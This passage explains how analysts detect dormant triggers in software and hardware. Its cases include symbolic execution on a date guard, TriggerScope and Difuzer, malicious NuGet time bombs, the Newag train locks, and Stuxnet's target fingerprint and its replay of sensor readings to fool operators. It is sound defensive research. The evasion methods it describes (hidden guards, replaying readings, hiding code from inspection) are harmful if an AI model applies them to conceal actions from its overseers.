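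Attackers have used the same approach on Linux. Rapid7's *unmasking the new stealthy BPFDoor variants* describes a backdoor in telecommunications networks that inspects traffic inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It has no open port and no regular contact with its operators, and Rapid7 reports that it activates only when it receives a specially made packet. Some versions deleted their own program file after starting, which hid them from searches of the disk but left a running program with no file. Software updates can also cause this, but restarting the affected program normally clears it. BPFDoor's operators changed it as security companies learned its traces, so a clean scan rules out only the versions that the scanner covers.

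### Knowing that something is there

A trace can reveal a hidden component without revealing what it will do. Investigators learned nothing about the payload from the Justice Department's odd connection, and the half-second delay caused by the XZ backdoor would have been the same if the backdoor had been built to wipe disks.

Reading the code usually closes this gap. Davis Lu's kill switch, for example, had a fixed payload, so anyone who read the code could tell that it would lock out all users. But SUNBURST, the XZ backdoor and SLEEPWALKER carry out commands that their operators send later, so an examiner can at best list what those commands could do.

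For SLEEPWALKER, that list has 23 instructions, including ones that run new code in memory and move data to other machines. TechRadar's description of the file as containing "no malicious code" is misleading, because the file contains the code for an attack, even though its only orders are to listen. PolySwarm, however, cautions that the presence of a capability does not show that anyone used it.

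An examiner can also trigger SLEEPWALKER's guard in an isolated copy, because the key is in the file and Reichel recovered it. But the examiner would have to write the commands too, so the experiment would confirm how the guard works without revealing what the operators had planned. The examiner can report the guard and the range of possible payloads as "found", which is enough to justify removing the software, but the actual harm remains undecided.

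### What it would take to leave no trace

A dormant trigger could avoid every trace in the table if all of these were true:

- The guard and payload are part of software that belongs on the machine, and arrived with it.
- That software already starts by itself, so the attacker needs no extra start-up entry.
- The guard reads only information that the software reads anyway.
- The extra work is too small to measure.
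- The payload needs no further files and no contact with an operator before it fires.

Lu's kill switch came close to leaving no unusual trace, because it was in software that Eaton already ran, and a login system has ordinary reasons to query the company's directory of accounts.

How small the extra work has to be depends on how much the measurements vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a delay d, at the usual 5% significance level, an examiner needs to time each version of the program about

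`n = 16 × (s/d)^2`

times, where s is the standard deviation of a single timing. Suppose s is 0.05 seconds for a login. For the XZ backdoor, d was about 0.5 seconds, so the formula gives less than one, and a single login on each version would probably have been enough. A guard that compares two dates might take 10 nanoseconds. Detecting that would take about 400 trillion logins on each version, or several million years at 0.3 seconds each.

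Counting executed instructions is much more precise than timing them, and in a program that runs the same way every time it could expose even a single comparison. But the count is of little use without a clean version of the program to measure it against. If the guard has been there since the first release, no clean version exists. If it came with an update, the examiner has to separate it from every legitimate change in that update, which requires reading the code instead of relying on the count.

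## Searching code for suspicious conditions

The code that checks for a trigger, called the guard, must be somewhere in the program. An examiner who has the code can therefore look for the guard and work out what would satisfy it, without waiting for the trigger date or owning the target machine. Studying a program without running it is called static analysis.

The simplest method is a text search. The examiner lists every place where the program reads the clock, then reads the lines that follow. A large program may read the clock in hundreds of places, and the time often goes through several calculations before the program compares it with anything. A technique called symbolic execution follows the value through those calculations automatically.

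### Working out the date

This ten-line program has a date guard:

```
1   d = days since 1 January 2025
2   k = 3*d + 40
3   if k > 4000:
4       if k < 4004:
5           payload()
6       else:
7           save()
8   else:
9       save()
10  close()
```

The trigger date doesn't appear anywhere in it, and 4000 and 4004 look like ordinary limits. When the program runs normally, `d` has one value and the program takes one path. Symbolic execution leaves `d` unknown and follows every path:

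1. At line 2, record `k` as the expression 3d + 40.
2. At line 3, split into two paths. One carries the condition 3d + 40 > 4000, and the other carries 3d + 40 ≤ 4000.
3. At line 4, split again. The path that reaches the payload now carries both 3d + 40 > 4000 and 3d + 40 < 4004. Together, these are its path condition.
4. Give the path condition to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true. Here `d` must be above 1,320 and below 1,321⅓, so it is 1,321.
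5. Count 1,321 days from 1 January 2025 to get 14 August 2028. Then set the clock of an isolated copy to that day and see whether the payload fires.

A tester who moved the clock forward a month at a time would probably have skipped the one day that matters. The solver can also show that a path is impossible. If line 4 compared `k` with 4002, no whole number of days would meet both conditions, and the solver would prove that the program can't reach line 5 on any date.

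### Trying it on real malware

Malware rarely comes with source code, and it often hides its instructions until it runs. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues) addresses this by combining symbolic execution with ordinary execution. Its tool, MineSweeper, runs the malware in an emulator, a software imitation of a whole computer. The user selects inputs that might contain the trigger, such as the clock or the network. MineSweeper treats those inputs as unknown and runs everything else normally, which keeps the symbolic formulas short.

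Their worked example is a worm that attacks a website at 10:06 on 9 November. A tester who set the clock to a random minute of the year would have a 1 in 525,600 chance of seeing the attack, while the solver finds the minute directly. The whole analysis usually took less than 30 minutes per sample, but they tested few samples. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, say that a technical report on a system of this design covered only four.

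Moser and colleagues' own experiment, from 2007, was much larger. Their tool starts with a normal run and saves a snapshot whenever the program makes a decision based on a tracked input, such as the time or the existence of a file. It later returns to the snapshot, changes the input so that the decision goes the other way, and lets the program continue. They ran it on all 308 malware samples that an antivirus company had given them:

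| Result | Samples |
|---|---|
| Read at least one tracked input | 229 |
| Made a decision based on one | 172 |
| Ran over 10% more code than in a normal run | 151 |
| Ran over 200% more code than in a normal run | 43 |

About half of the samples contained a substantial amount of code that a single run would have missed. The largest gain came from a version of the Plexus worm, which runs its payload only if its own file name contains certain characters. The copy the researchers received had a different name, so a normal run showed very little.

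Some of the extra code was less interesting. For example, many samples check whether another copy of themselves is already running, and exit if it is. The tool had only 100 seconds for each sample, and 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths when the time ran out. The experiment is good evidence that the method finds hidden behaviour, but it could not rule out further hidden behaviour in those 42%.

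### Where the search stops

Every decision can double the number of paths. A program with 40 independent decisions has about a trillion paths, and exploring them at a thousand a second would take 35 years. Loops are worse because each pass adds another decision, and there may be no upper limit if an input sets the number of passes. MineSweeper tries each loop once and puts further passes at the end of its queue, so it could easily fail to explore a guard that becomes true on the thousandth pass.

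The solver can also fail on a single path. It can easily reverse 3d + 40, but a guard can put its input through a hash function, which is designed to be impractical to reverse. Brumley and colleagues suggest following the branch anyway, so that the examiner can see the payload without knowing what would trigger it. Moser and colleagues point out that repeated decisions the tool can't reverse could themselves be a reason for a person to examine the program more closely.

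There is also a theoretical limit, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide such a property for every program. "Can fire a payload" is a property of this kind, and the reason it is undecidable is fairly simple. Take any harmless program Q and build a new one:

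`run Q, then payload`

The payload fires only if Q finishes. A perfect payload detector could therefore determine, for every program Q, whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

The theorem rules out a tool that gives a correct answer for every program. A tool can still analyse code for triggers if it sometimes answers "don't know", or if it flags every program that might have a payload and so raises some false alarms. It is also still possible to settle the question for a particular program, as with the ten lines above.

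Strictly, Rice's theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so an exhaustive search would eventually end. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, and examiners would run out of time long before checking them all. A buyer can sometimes help by requiring simpler code, such as a controller program in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of passes.

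### Honest programs check dates too

A successful search produces a list of conditions that depend on the date or the machine's location. The examiner still has to decide which of them are malicious, and most won't be.

In *TriggerScope* (2016), Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues tried to automate this decision for Android apps. Their tool looks for conditions that compare the time, the location or an incoming text message with a value written into the code. It then checks whether each condition controls a sensitive operation, such as connecting to the internet. Of 4,950 apps that used the time, 1,026 had a time check that controlled some code, 302 had a suspicious time check, and 30 had one that controlled a sensitive operation. Further filters reduced the 30 apps to 10.

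TriggerScope flagged all 14 malicious apps and 35 of about 9,300 supposedly harmless ones, or 0.38%. But a contractor had written 11 of the 14 malicious apps to imitate state-sponsored malware, so detecting all 14 is only weak evidence that TriggerScope would detect malware written by real attackers.

The 35 flagged apps show how similar benign and malicious guards can look. One app displayed "Welcome to Yamagata Station!" when the phone was at that station in Japan. In code, this check has the same form as one that triggers a payload only at a particular military base. Another app, RemoteLock, let its owner lock and unlock a phone by texting a keyword of their choice. It also accepted a long fixed string its developer had hard-coded. Fratantonio and colleagues installed the app and used that string to unlock a phone. They still counted the app as a false alarm because they had decided in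 advance to treat every app from Google's store as harmless.

Samhi and Bartel (2021) tried to reproduce TriggerScope's 0.38% false-alarm rate and estimated a rate of at least 17%. TriggerScope wasn't public, so for *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps* they rebuilt it from the published description and ran their version on 508,122 apps. It finished analyzing 405,810 of them and flagged 99,651. Of the triggers it reported, 98% were time checks.

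They could get the rate down to around 0.3%, but only by greatly narrowing what the tool checked. One way was to ignore all code outside the app's own package, which in some apps was more than 93% of the code. Another was to delete about 90% of the list of sensitive operations, after which the tool missed between 70% and 95% of malicious apps. TriggerScope's creators read the paper and saw no significant problem with the rebuilt version. The original may have used some filter that its description left out, but as far as anyone outside the project can tell, the low rate isn't reproducible.

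The difference matters a lot because logic bombs are rare. Suppose that one app in 1,000 contains one and that a tool catches them all. Samhi and Bartel could usually find the malicious code in an app within two minutes by using the tool's output, so the table assumes two minutes for each flagged app.

| False-alarm rate | Logic bombs flagged, per million apps | Harmless apps flagged | Share of flags that are real | Time to check them all |
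|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 1,000 | 3,800 | 21% | 160 hours |
| 17% | 1,000 | 170,000 | 0.6% | 5,700 hours |

An app store could handle the workload in the first row, but the workload in the second would take one person, working full-time, about three years per million apps.

In *Difuzer*, Samhi, Li and colleagues (2021) tried to learn what normal conditions look like instead of writing rules for suspicious ones. They collected 10,000 conditions from harmless apps and described each by nine features. One feature is whether the code that the condition guards uses the value the condition tested. A harmless app that checks the phone's location often uses it, while a malicious payload is usually unrelated to its trigger. Another feature is how many functions the program calls only from the guarded code. Difuzer flags conditions that are unlike the normal ones.

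Samhi and colleagues' tool flagged 259 of 10,000 malicious apps, excluding code from shared libraries. They checked 102 of these by hand and confirmed logic bombs in 30. Their reimplementation of TriggerScope found only two of those 30. In a sample of apps that TriggerScope had flagged, each tool found logic bombs that the other had missed.

Difuzer also flagged 354 of 10,000 harmless apps, a slightly higher rate than for the malicious ones, so a flag is no evidence that an app is malicious. But Samhi and colleagues designed Difuzer to show analysts where in an app to read first, and it cut the average number of conditions per malicious app from 14.6 to 0.24.

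False alarms are a much smaller problem for an examiner with a single program than for an app store. Reading 15 conditions takes an afternoon, and the examiner can ask the supplier to explain any that seem odd. If the program is important enough, the most sensitive settings are worth the extra reading.

### Looking for code that never runs

An examiner can also use the fact that a dormant payload hasn't run yet. Programmers often measure code coverage, a record of which lines ran during testing. If the tests of a 100,000-line program run 90% of it, and nobody saw a payload fire, then any payload written as separate lines must be in the other 10,000. Clean tests are almost no evidence that a program lacks rare triggers, but the coverage record can still reduce the code an examiner has to read by nine tenths.

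Most of those 10,000 lines will be legitimate, because programs contain a lot of code for handling rare errors. A payload also doesn't need its own lines. A line that calculates how far to open a valve can give a harmless or dangerous result depending on a number it reads from elsewhere, and the coverage report would still mark that line as tested.

Chip designers have the same problem, and nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) considers a rogue designer who hides a malicious circuit in a processor design before the final tests. It uses a small circuit with two control signals, each 0 or 1, to show why ordinary test coverage isn't enough. Tests that use three of the four combinations exercise every line of the design, but only the fourth combination activates the attack.

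Their alternative, unused circuit identification, looks for circuitry that never affects an output during the tests, even if the tests exercise it. In the small example, the output matches the honest signal in every test. The circuit between them is suspicious because a plain wire would have given the same results.

BlueChip, a system built by Hicks and colleagues, removes a suspicious circuit from the design and adds a check that detects when the processor would have used it. Software then carries out the instruction another way. This stops the attack if the circuit was malicious. Removing a harmless circuit slows the processor but doesn't change its results, so nobody has to decide whether the circuit was malicious. BlueChip stopped all three attacks that the team tried on a working processor, with a small loss of speed.

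Three attacks is not many, and their designers had no reason to avoid a method that didn't exist yet. A year later, in *Defeating UCI*, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, a group that included two of the same researchers, constructed malicious circuits that pass the design tests without looking unused. In general terms, an attacker can do this by giving every part of the circuit a visible effect during ordinary operation and making only a particular combination of them harmful. An examiner using the method can rule out hidden circuits that have no effect in the tests, but not ones whose designer knew about the method.

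### The NuGet packages

The nine malicious NuGet packages that the software security company Socket reported in November 2025 are a good test of these ideas because most of their trigger dates are still in the future.

The guard is easy to understand once someone reaches it. Pandya prints the code from one of the packages for SQL Server, a Microsoft database. It adds a function that runs with every database query and compares the current time with August 8, 2027. If the date has passed, the function picks a random whole number from 1 to 99 and shuts down the whole application if the number is above 80. In the notation of path conditions, the payload needs

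`now > 8 August 2027 and r > 80`

where r is the random number. To a solver, the random number is just another unknown, and any value above 80 will do. A single analysis gives both parts of the condition.

A text search would have been less reliable. In this package, the year, month and day are three separate numbers with names such as `y` and `m`. In the packages that fire after November 29, 2028, the date is a 13-digit count of milliseconds since the start of 1970, so searching the code for "2028" would not find it.

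Clock checks, random numbers and forced shutdowns are each common in ordinary programs, but it is very hard to find a legitimate reason to combine them in a package that is supposed to help with database queries. Free trial software also checks the date, but it normally displays a notice that the trial has expired, and it doesn't need to generate a random number first.

In the first payload of Sharp7Extend, the package for industrial controllers, the comparison is reversed, so the crashes start at installation and stop in June 2028. An examiner who expected a time bomb might overlook the single character that sets the direction of the comparison and conclude from the date that nothing would happen before then.

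The package's second payload makes commands to the controller fail. Its guard tries to read a date from an encrypted entry in the program's settings, but the package comes with no such entry, so the read always fails and the code falls back on the random delay of 30 to 90 minutes. An examiner who read only this function would reasonably report that the date was unknown, so finding the real trigger also requires checking the settings.

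The attacker had taken some care to get past human reviewers. Sharp7Extend contains a complete, unmodified copy of Sharp7, the legitimate library whose name it imitates. The same account also published three harmless packages. A reviewer who sampled a few files would most likely have seen only harmless code.

Pandya's report shows Socket's AI scanner flagging both the malicious code in Sharp7Extend and the imitation of Sharp7's name. AI models suit this work because they can compare what code does with the package's stated purpose, a judgement that TriggerScope and Difuzer leave to a person. But the report doesn't give the scanner's false-alarm rate, so readers can't easily tell how much human checking it saves.

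The packages had been public since 2023 and 2024, and anyone could read their code, but apparently nobody reported the problem before Socket did. NuGet has since removed the packages, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*, but the 2027 and 2028 trigger dates still apply in applications that already include them. The owners of those applications have the easiest task in this section because they only need to search for nine known names.

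### The Newag trains

The Polish manufacturer Newag makes Impuls passenger trains. For years, some of them broke down in suspicious ways, often after a company other than Newag had maintained them, according to an article by the journalist Michał Woźniak that mjd.id.au (2024) republished. One of those companies, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), asked Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, for help. The group copied the software from the trains' onboard computers and disassembled it, turning the machine instructions into a form that people can read.

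Dragon Sector reported finding conditions that depended on location and date. Some compared the train's position with the coordinates of repair yards, including ones that belonged to Newag's competitors, and stopped the train from moving after it had spent some time at one of them. A location check alone would not be very suspicious, since train software also uses location for ordinary tasks such as announcing the next station, but a list that includes competitors' repair yards is much harder to explain. Newag has denied planting any such locks.

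The investigation began because trains stopped working, so at least one payload had probably fired before anyone read the code. Reading it also revealed conditions that no train had yet met.

In a dispute like this, the manufacturer can suggest that the examiners altered the software. Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that Newag has accepted that Dragon Sector did not modify the software. This makes it much more likely that the conditions were there before Dragon Sector examined it, though it doesn't establish who wrote them.

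Newag responded to the findings by suing SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw, alleging defamation and gross copyright infringement, according to *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024). The copyright case opened on August 28, 2024, with Newag demanding almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million). Neither article reports a judgment. A buyer who may need to disassemble a supplier's software would benefit from getting permission in the purchase contract.

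## Reading a target fingerprint: Stuxnet

The guard in the Stuxnet worm was harder to interpret than the list of repair yards in the Newag software, which made sense as soon as somebody put the coordinates on a map. By September 2010, analysts had all of the worm's controller code in readable form, but they needed another six weeks and an outsider's help to learn what kind of machine it was meant for.

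A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in a very fast rotor. Stuxnet's target, the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz, ran its centrifuges in groups of 164 called cascades. A frequency converter drive ("drive" from here on) set the speed of each centrifuge's electric motor, and a PLC controlled the drives. Engineers program a Siemens PLC from a Windows PC running Siemens's Step 7 software, and can then disconnect the PC.

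Stuxnet's carrier spread between Windows PCs. On those with Step 7, it replaced the software library that exchanges code with the PLC. This let it write its own code into a controller and filter what an engineer saw when reading the code back. The 1.x versions, from 2009 and 2010, changed the speed of the centrifuges, while the older version 0.5 closed their valves.

### The guard, check by check

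The most detailed account of the 1.x guard is the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* from the American security company Symantec, which last revised it in February 2011. The guard made four checks. An "h" at the end of a number means it is hexadecimal.

| Check | Value in the code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 6ES7-315-2 | A small controller in Siemens's S7-300 series |
| Network module | 0100CB2Ch at position 50h | A CP 342-5, a plug-in module for Profibus, which is a network that links controllers to machinery |
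| Drives | 7050h and 9500h, at least 33 times in total | 7050h is a drive from Fararo Paya in Tehran, and 9500h is a Vacon NX drive from Finland |
| Speed | 807 to 1,210 Hz, for about 13 days | Motors turning at 48,420 to 72,600 revolutions per minute |

The first three checks ran on the PC. The second and third read the controller's system data, a stored description of the hardware attached to it. If any of the three failed, Stuxnet didn't write the speed attack to the controller. The fourth check ran inside the controller and determined when the payload would activate.

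Because system data only describes the hardware, a test bench could probably have passed the first three checks with one controller and a configuration that listed 33 drives, without the drives themselves. To pass the fourth, the bench would also have needed something to report plausible motor speeds for nearly two weeks.

Each Profibus network in the attack had 31 drives, so 33 drives need at least two networks. A full cascade of 164 drives needs six networks, because five would reach only 155. Six is also the most the payload supported. Siemens's documentation recommends no more than four of these modules on this controller, so the arrangement was probably rare.

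*Stuxnet*, a set of conference slides (O Murchu, 2010), gives the threshold as more than 33, while the later dossier gives it as 33 or more. The dossier is more detailed and probably right, but an examiner trying to satisfy the guard would be safer listing 34, which meets either threshold.

The carrier had its own conditions for running. It quit on 64-bit Windows, on any PC with a particular value in its Windows registry (a database of settings), and on any date after June 24, 2012. An analyst in 2010 who set the clock three years ahead to look for a date trigger would have prevented the infection.

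### What the numbers meant

O Murchu's slides already contain 7050h and 9500h. The team had translated all of the controller code by then but was still "unsure of real world effects". A PLC program mostly reads numbered inputs and sets numbered outputs. Whether a given output runs a pump or a conveyor belt depends on the wiring, which the program doesn't describe.

Symantec asked the public for help, and a Dutch Profibus expert replied. Tofino Security's *Stuxnet Lesson* identifies the expert as Rob Hulsebos. The two values were Profibus identification numbers, which an industry body assigns to each type of device a manufacturer makes. They looked arbitrary to malware analysts, who had no reason to check them against that body's register.

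Symantec announced the finding on November 12, 2010. Once the analysts knew that the devices were drives, they could also use the speed range to narrow down the target. Few machines run at 807 to 1,210 Hz, and the United States controls exports of efficient drives above 600 Hz because they can be used to enrich uranium. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) gives the normal speed of Iran's IR-1 centrifuge as 63,000 revolutions per minute, or 1,050 Hz, which is close to the middle of the range.

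Langner, a German specialist in the security of industrial control systems, also narrowed down the target from its configuration:

1. This controller has two Profibus connections built in, yet Stuxnet required an extra module. The plant must have relied heavily on Profibus.
2. The code addressed up to six networks of 31 devices, or 186 in all. A small controller can't do much for so many, and the code set only a few parameters on each, so the devices were either very simple or did their own regulating.
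3. The payload took control away from the normal program for minutes at a time. The attackers must have expected nobody to notice, so operators were probably not watching these devices closely.

This was enough to rule out a power plant as the target of the speed attack, and Langner considered ruling out targets the most important part of the exercise. But it did not rule out Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr as the target of Stuxnet's second attack routine, which analysis of version 0.5 later tied to Natanz as well. The configuration could narrow the list of candidates, but choosing among the rest required more specific evidence.

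### Thirteen days of normal running

Inside a matching controller, the guard counted events, meaning reports from a drive that its motor was running in the expected range. It updated the count once a minute and added at most 60 events each time. The counter started at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104, so the shortest possible wait was

`(2,299,104 − 1,187,136) / 60 = 18,532.8 minutes = 12.87 days`

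which the dossier gives as 12.8 days. The code then waited two more hours before firing. After each attack the counter restarted from zero, so later waits were longer:

`2,299,104 / 60 = 38,318.4 minutes = 26.6 days`

A full cascade has 164 drives, so it could reach 60 events a minute even with more than half of them switched off. At a plant with only 33 drives, each reporting once a minute, the first wait would have taken 23.4 days.

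Setting the controller's clock forward would not have skipped the wait, because the counter rose only when running drives reported in. A two-week test on a realistic copy would have included the first attack, with about a day to spare. The one shortcut was that when any controller finished its wait, the infected PC could signal the others on the same network to start immediately.

In the first attack, the payload raised the drives to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes. That is 84,600 revolutions per minute, about a third above normal. Stress in a spinning rotor grows with the square of its speed, so this raised the stress by about 80%. The second attack, almost four weeks later, took 50 minutes. It slowed the motors to 2 Hz, nearly a standstill, and then brought them back to 1,064 Hz. Langner explains that as a rotor slows down and speeds up, it passes through several speeds at which it vibrates, and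 it can break at any of them. The two attacks then alternated.

Together they took 65 minutes out of every 53 days or so. An engineer who measured a rotor's speed at a random moment would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it wrong.

### Version 0.5 and the engineers' labels

The older version had a much more specific fingerprint. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5* (2013), describe an attack on the S7-417, a larger Siemens controller that ran the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades at Natanz. This version recognised its target by reading the labels engineers had given each device in their Step 7 project.

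Symantec gives the example of PV-A21-8-160, the label for a valve at centrifuge 160 in cascade 8 of module A21. The code accepted only modules A21 to A28, with at most 18 cascades per module and 164 centrifuges per cascade. It was also written for cascades of 15 stages, containing 2, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 20, 24, 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 centrifuges. All of this matched the published layout of Natanz.

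This is far better evidence of the target than a range of motor speeds. Several kinds of machine might run at 1,000 Hz, but another plant is very unlikely to have the same module names and the same 15 stage sizes. The precision also made the guard fragile. Langner notes that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made the attack useless.

After recognising the plant, version 0.5 waited for steady operation. Among other conditions, each cascade had to be either shut down or at least three days into its run, the valves had to have stopped moving, and most pressures had to be in the expected range. One cascade also had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them for a combined total of more than 297 days.

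Symantec's dossier, which analyses leftovers of this attack in the 1.x versions, describes code that tracks six cascades. With six cascades, the 297-day condition never makes a difference. If they have run for more than 297 days in total, they have averaged more than 49.5 days each, so at least one must already have passed 35 days. The condition could matter only if the total covered at least nine cascades. For example, 18 cascades that started together would reach 297 days in total after 16.5 days.

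When the payload fired, it closed the valves of 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade while gas continued to flow in. McDonald and colleagues found that the code was written for the pressure to reach up to five times its normal value, at which the gas could turn solid. Langner argues that the attackers monitored the pressure closely to avoid such obvious damage and make the rotors wear out early instead. The code is consistent with either aim, obvious damage or early wear, and nobody outside the operation knows whether this attack ever worked.

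### Hiding the attack while it ran

Most of the payloads described so far, such as Davis Lu's lockout, are obvious once they fire. Stuxnet also tried to hide its payload.

Before closing any valves, version 0.5 recorded the controller's inputs once a second for 21 seconds, then replayed the recording in a loop until the attack ended. Operators saw normal readings on their screens. The controller's legitimate program kept running and received the same readings, but it could no longer move the valves. Any alarm that relied on these readings would have stayed silent.

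An attack that ran for two hours would have repeated the loop about 350 times. Real pressure readings fluctuate, so they should almost never repeat exactly for that long. An examiner with second-by-second logs could look for such repeats, though a log with one reading a minute might not show them.

Symantec and Langner disagree about how the 1.x versions hid the speed attack. According to Symantec, Stuxnet recorded the drives' earlier speeds and played them back to WinCC, Siemens's monitoring software, through the replaced library on the PC. Langner calls it a common misconception that the speed attack recorded and replayed input signals, and says only the valve attack did. In his account, the payload suspended the controller's normal program, so the speeds in the controller's memory stopped updating and the screen kept showing the last normal values.

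These accounts may describe different parts of the code, and in both the operator sees a normal speed. But the difference would matter to an examiner who connected a clean PC during an attack. If only the infected PC falsified the speeds, the clean PC could show the real ones, but if the controller's memory was out of date, every PC would show the same wrong speeds.

In either case, a measurement that bypassed the controller, such as a separate speed sensor on a few centrifuges, would have revealed the change. Langner points out that anyone in the hall who took off their ear protection could hear a cascade slowing from 63,000 to 120 revolutions per minute.

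Reading the controller's code had a similar problem. If an engineer requested the code through an infected PC, Stuxnet removed its additions from the copy it returned and left its own blocks out of the list. Reading the same controller from a clean PC revealed both. An examiner therefore also has to check the software used to read the controller.

### What a monitor would have shown

For the 1.x versions, the evidence depended on where someone looked and when.

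| Situation | PC and network | Controller | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office PC | New drivers and start-up entries, infected USB sticks, traffic to other PCs and two web domains | None attached | None attached |
| Controller that doesn't match | The same, plus a replaced Step 7 library and repeated queries to the controller | Normal program only | Normal |
| Matching controller during the wait | As above | Extra code, visible only from a clean PC | Normal |
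| Matching controller during the attack | As above, with normal speeds on the screen | Normal program suspended for 15 or 50 minutes | Motors at 1,410 Hz, or at 2 Hz and then 1,064 Hz |

As a minor exception to the second row, the 1.x versions could leave pieces of the disabled valve attack on an S7-417, though the attack never ran. On other controllers that failed the check, even a perfect inspection would have found nothing, because the guard and payload were still on the PC.

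Anyone with an infected office PC had a copy of the entire attack. The worm's main file contained the controller code, encrypted in a way that analysts could undo without access to the target, so people who had never been near Natanz could work out the fingerprint.

The queries to the controller were probably the best clue for someone watching the plant's network. Symantec reports one query every five minutes, or 288 a day, but Langner recorded one every five seconds in the laboratory, which would be 17,280 a day, and thought that no specialist could have missed them. Langner also mentions a much simpler check, which is to search for a file named s7otbxsx.dll. Stuxnet gave the original Step 7 library that name when it replaced it, so the search would have identified an infected engineering PC, but only after somebody had found the worm and learned the file name.

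### The discovery in June 2010

In Wired, Zetter (2011) gives the usual account of Stuxnet's discovery. On June 17, 2010, Sergey Ulasen of VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, read a report that a customer's computer in Iran kept restarting.

Ulasen's account broadly supports this. In an interview, *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (Kaspersky, 2011), he described occasional blue-screen crashes and restarts on many of the customer's computers. He first suspected a conflict between installed programs, but ruled that out because the same crashes occurred on machines with a fresh copy of Windows. He discussed the problem by phone on a Saturday, then gained remote access to an infected computer the following Monday and found the malware.

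The date in the usual story is less certain. June 17, 2010 was a Thursday, and according to Symantec's timeline, VirusBlokAda reported the worm that day. If so, Ulasen must have heard about the crashes at least several days earlier.

It is unclear why the computers crashed, but an accidental fault in the carrier seems more likely than a deliberate restart. Ulasen treated the crashes as a flaw in otherwise expert work. Version 0.5 did include a driver that forced a blue-screen restart 20 days after installation, but that version stopped spreading in July 2009, so it should not have reached freshly installed machines in 2010. The dossier's list of 1.x components has no such driver.

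By then the 1.x versions had been spreading for a year. Antiy's *Extracting Defense Principles from Overlooked Details*, a 2026 retrospective from a Chinese security company, reports that Iran replaced about 2,000 centrifuges at Natanz between December 2009 and January 2010. Langner cautions that any problems at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause, and that nobody outside knows how many controllers were infected. The IR-1 centrifuge was unreliable and often broke anyway. Any damage the payload did to the centrifuges didn't lead anyone to the code. According to Antiy, Iran's investigators concentrated on faulty equipment and disloyal staff.

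### From the carrier to the payload

Analysts quickly learned a lot from the worm's carrier. It used several unpatched Windows flaws and signed its drivers with certificates stolen from two companies in Taiwan, so its makers had money and skill. It also looked for Siemens software, which suggested an industrial target. Symantec began monitoring the worm's reports to its control servers on July 20, 2010, and by late September had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

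Each copy of the worm also contained a record of the computers it had passed through. The analysts used 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

None of this showed what Stuxnet would do to a machine. The carrier was consistent with either sabotage or stealing designs from Iranian factories. The first evidence of sabotage came from the code for the controllers. Symantec reported on August 6 that Stuxnet could put hidden code on a PLC, and identified the drives on November 12, almost five months after VirusBlokAda's report. Symantec announced that day that it now understood the purpose of all of Stuxnet's code, but three months later its own dossier still described the aim of the valve attack as unknown.

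Antiy argues that Stuxnet's reputation for stealth is exaggerated. Most of its files were visible on the disk, and it copied programs between computers unencrypted, so ordinary monitoring of the plant's internal network could have caught it. This seems fair for the 1.x versions. But Antiy's table of traces combines files from versions 0.5 and 1.x, so it makes a typical infected computer look more conspicuous than it was.

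Version 0.5 had a much quieter carrier. It exploited no flaws in Windows and copied itself only through Step 7 project files. Somebody submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service on November 15, 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Langner says that the carrier looked much like a legitimate Step 7 project, or at worst a pirated one, and that its only odd feature was the lack of a copyright notice and licence.

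McDonald and colleagues published their analysis in 2013, more than five years after that submission, a delay similar to fast16's. By then, researchers already had an incomplete, disabled copy of the valve attack, which the attackers had left in the 1.x versions. Langner thinks version 0.5 might never have been found without those later, easily spotted versions.

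## Identifying the target from the code: fast16

Stuxnet's controller code contained two device numbers that a Profibus specialist could look up. Fast16, Windows sabotage software from 2005, changes the results of certain engineering calculations but identifies them only by fragments of another program's machine instructions and some numbers without units. Analysts could read what it did to those numbers and still not know what its victims were calculating.

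### From 2005 to 2026

Fast16 has two main files. The carrier, svcmgmt.exe, installs itself as a Windows service and copies itself to other computers on the same network. The guard and payload are in fast16.sys, a driver that runs inside the operating system. According to SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the build dates in the files are July 19, 2005, for the driver and August 30, 2005, for the carrier.

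Years later, somebody uploaded the carrier to VirusTotal, a public file-scanning service. SentinelOne, an American security company, wrote in April 2026 that the upload had happened nearly a decade earlier, which suggests 2016, but Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* dates it to October 2017. The upload attracted almost no attention. When SentinelOne published its analysis, only one antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged the file, with limited confidence.

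The name fast16 became public in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA). One leaked file listed drivers that the agency's operators might find on a target's computer, to help them avoid clashing with other countries' hackers. The note for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggested that the NSA or an ally had made it, but not what it was for.

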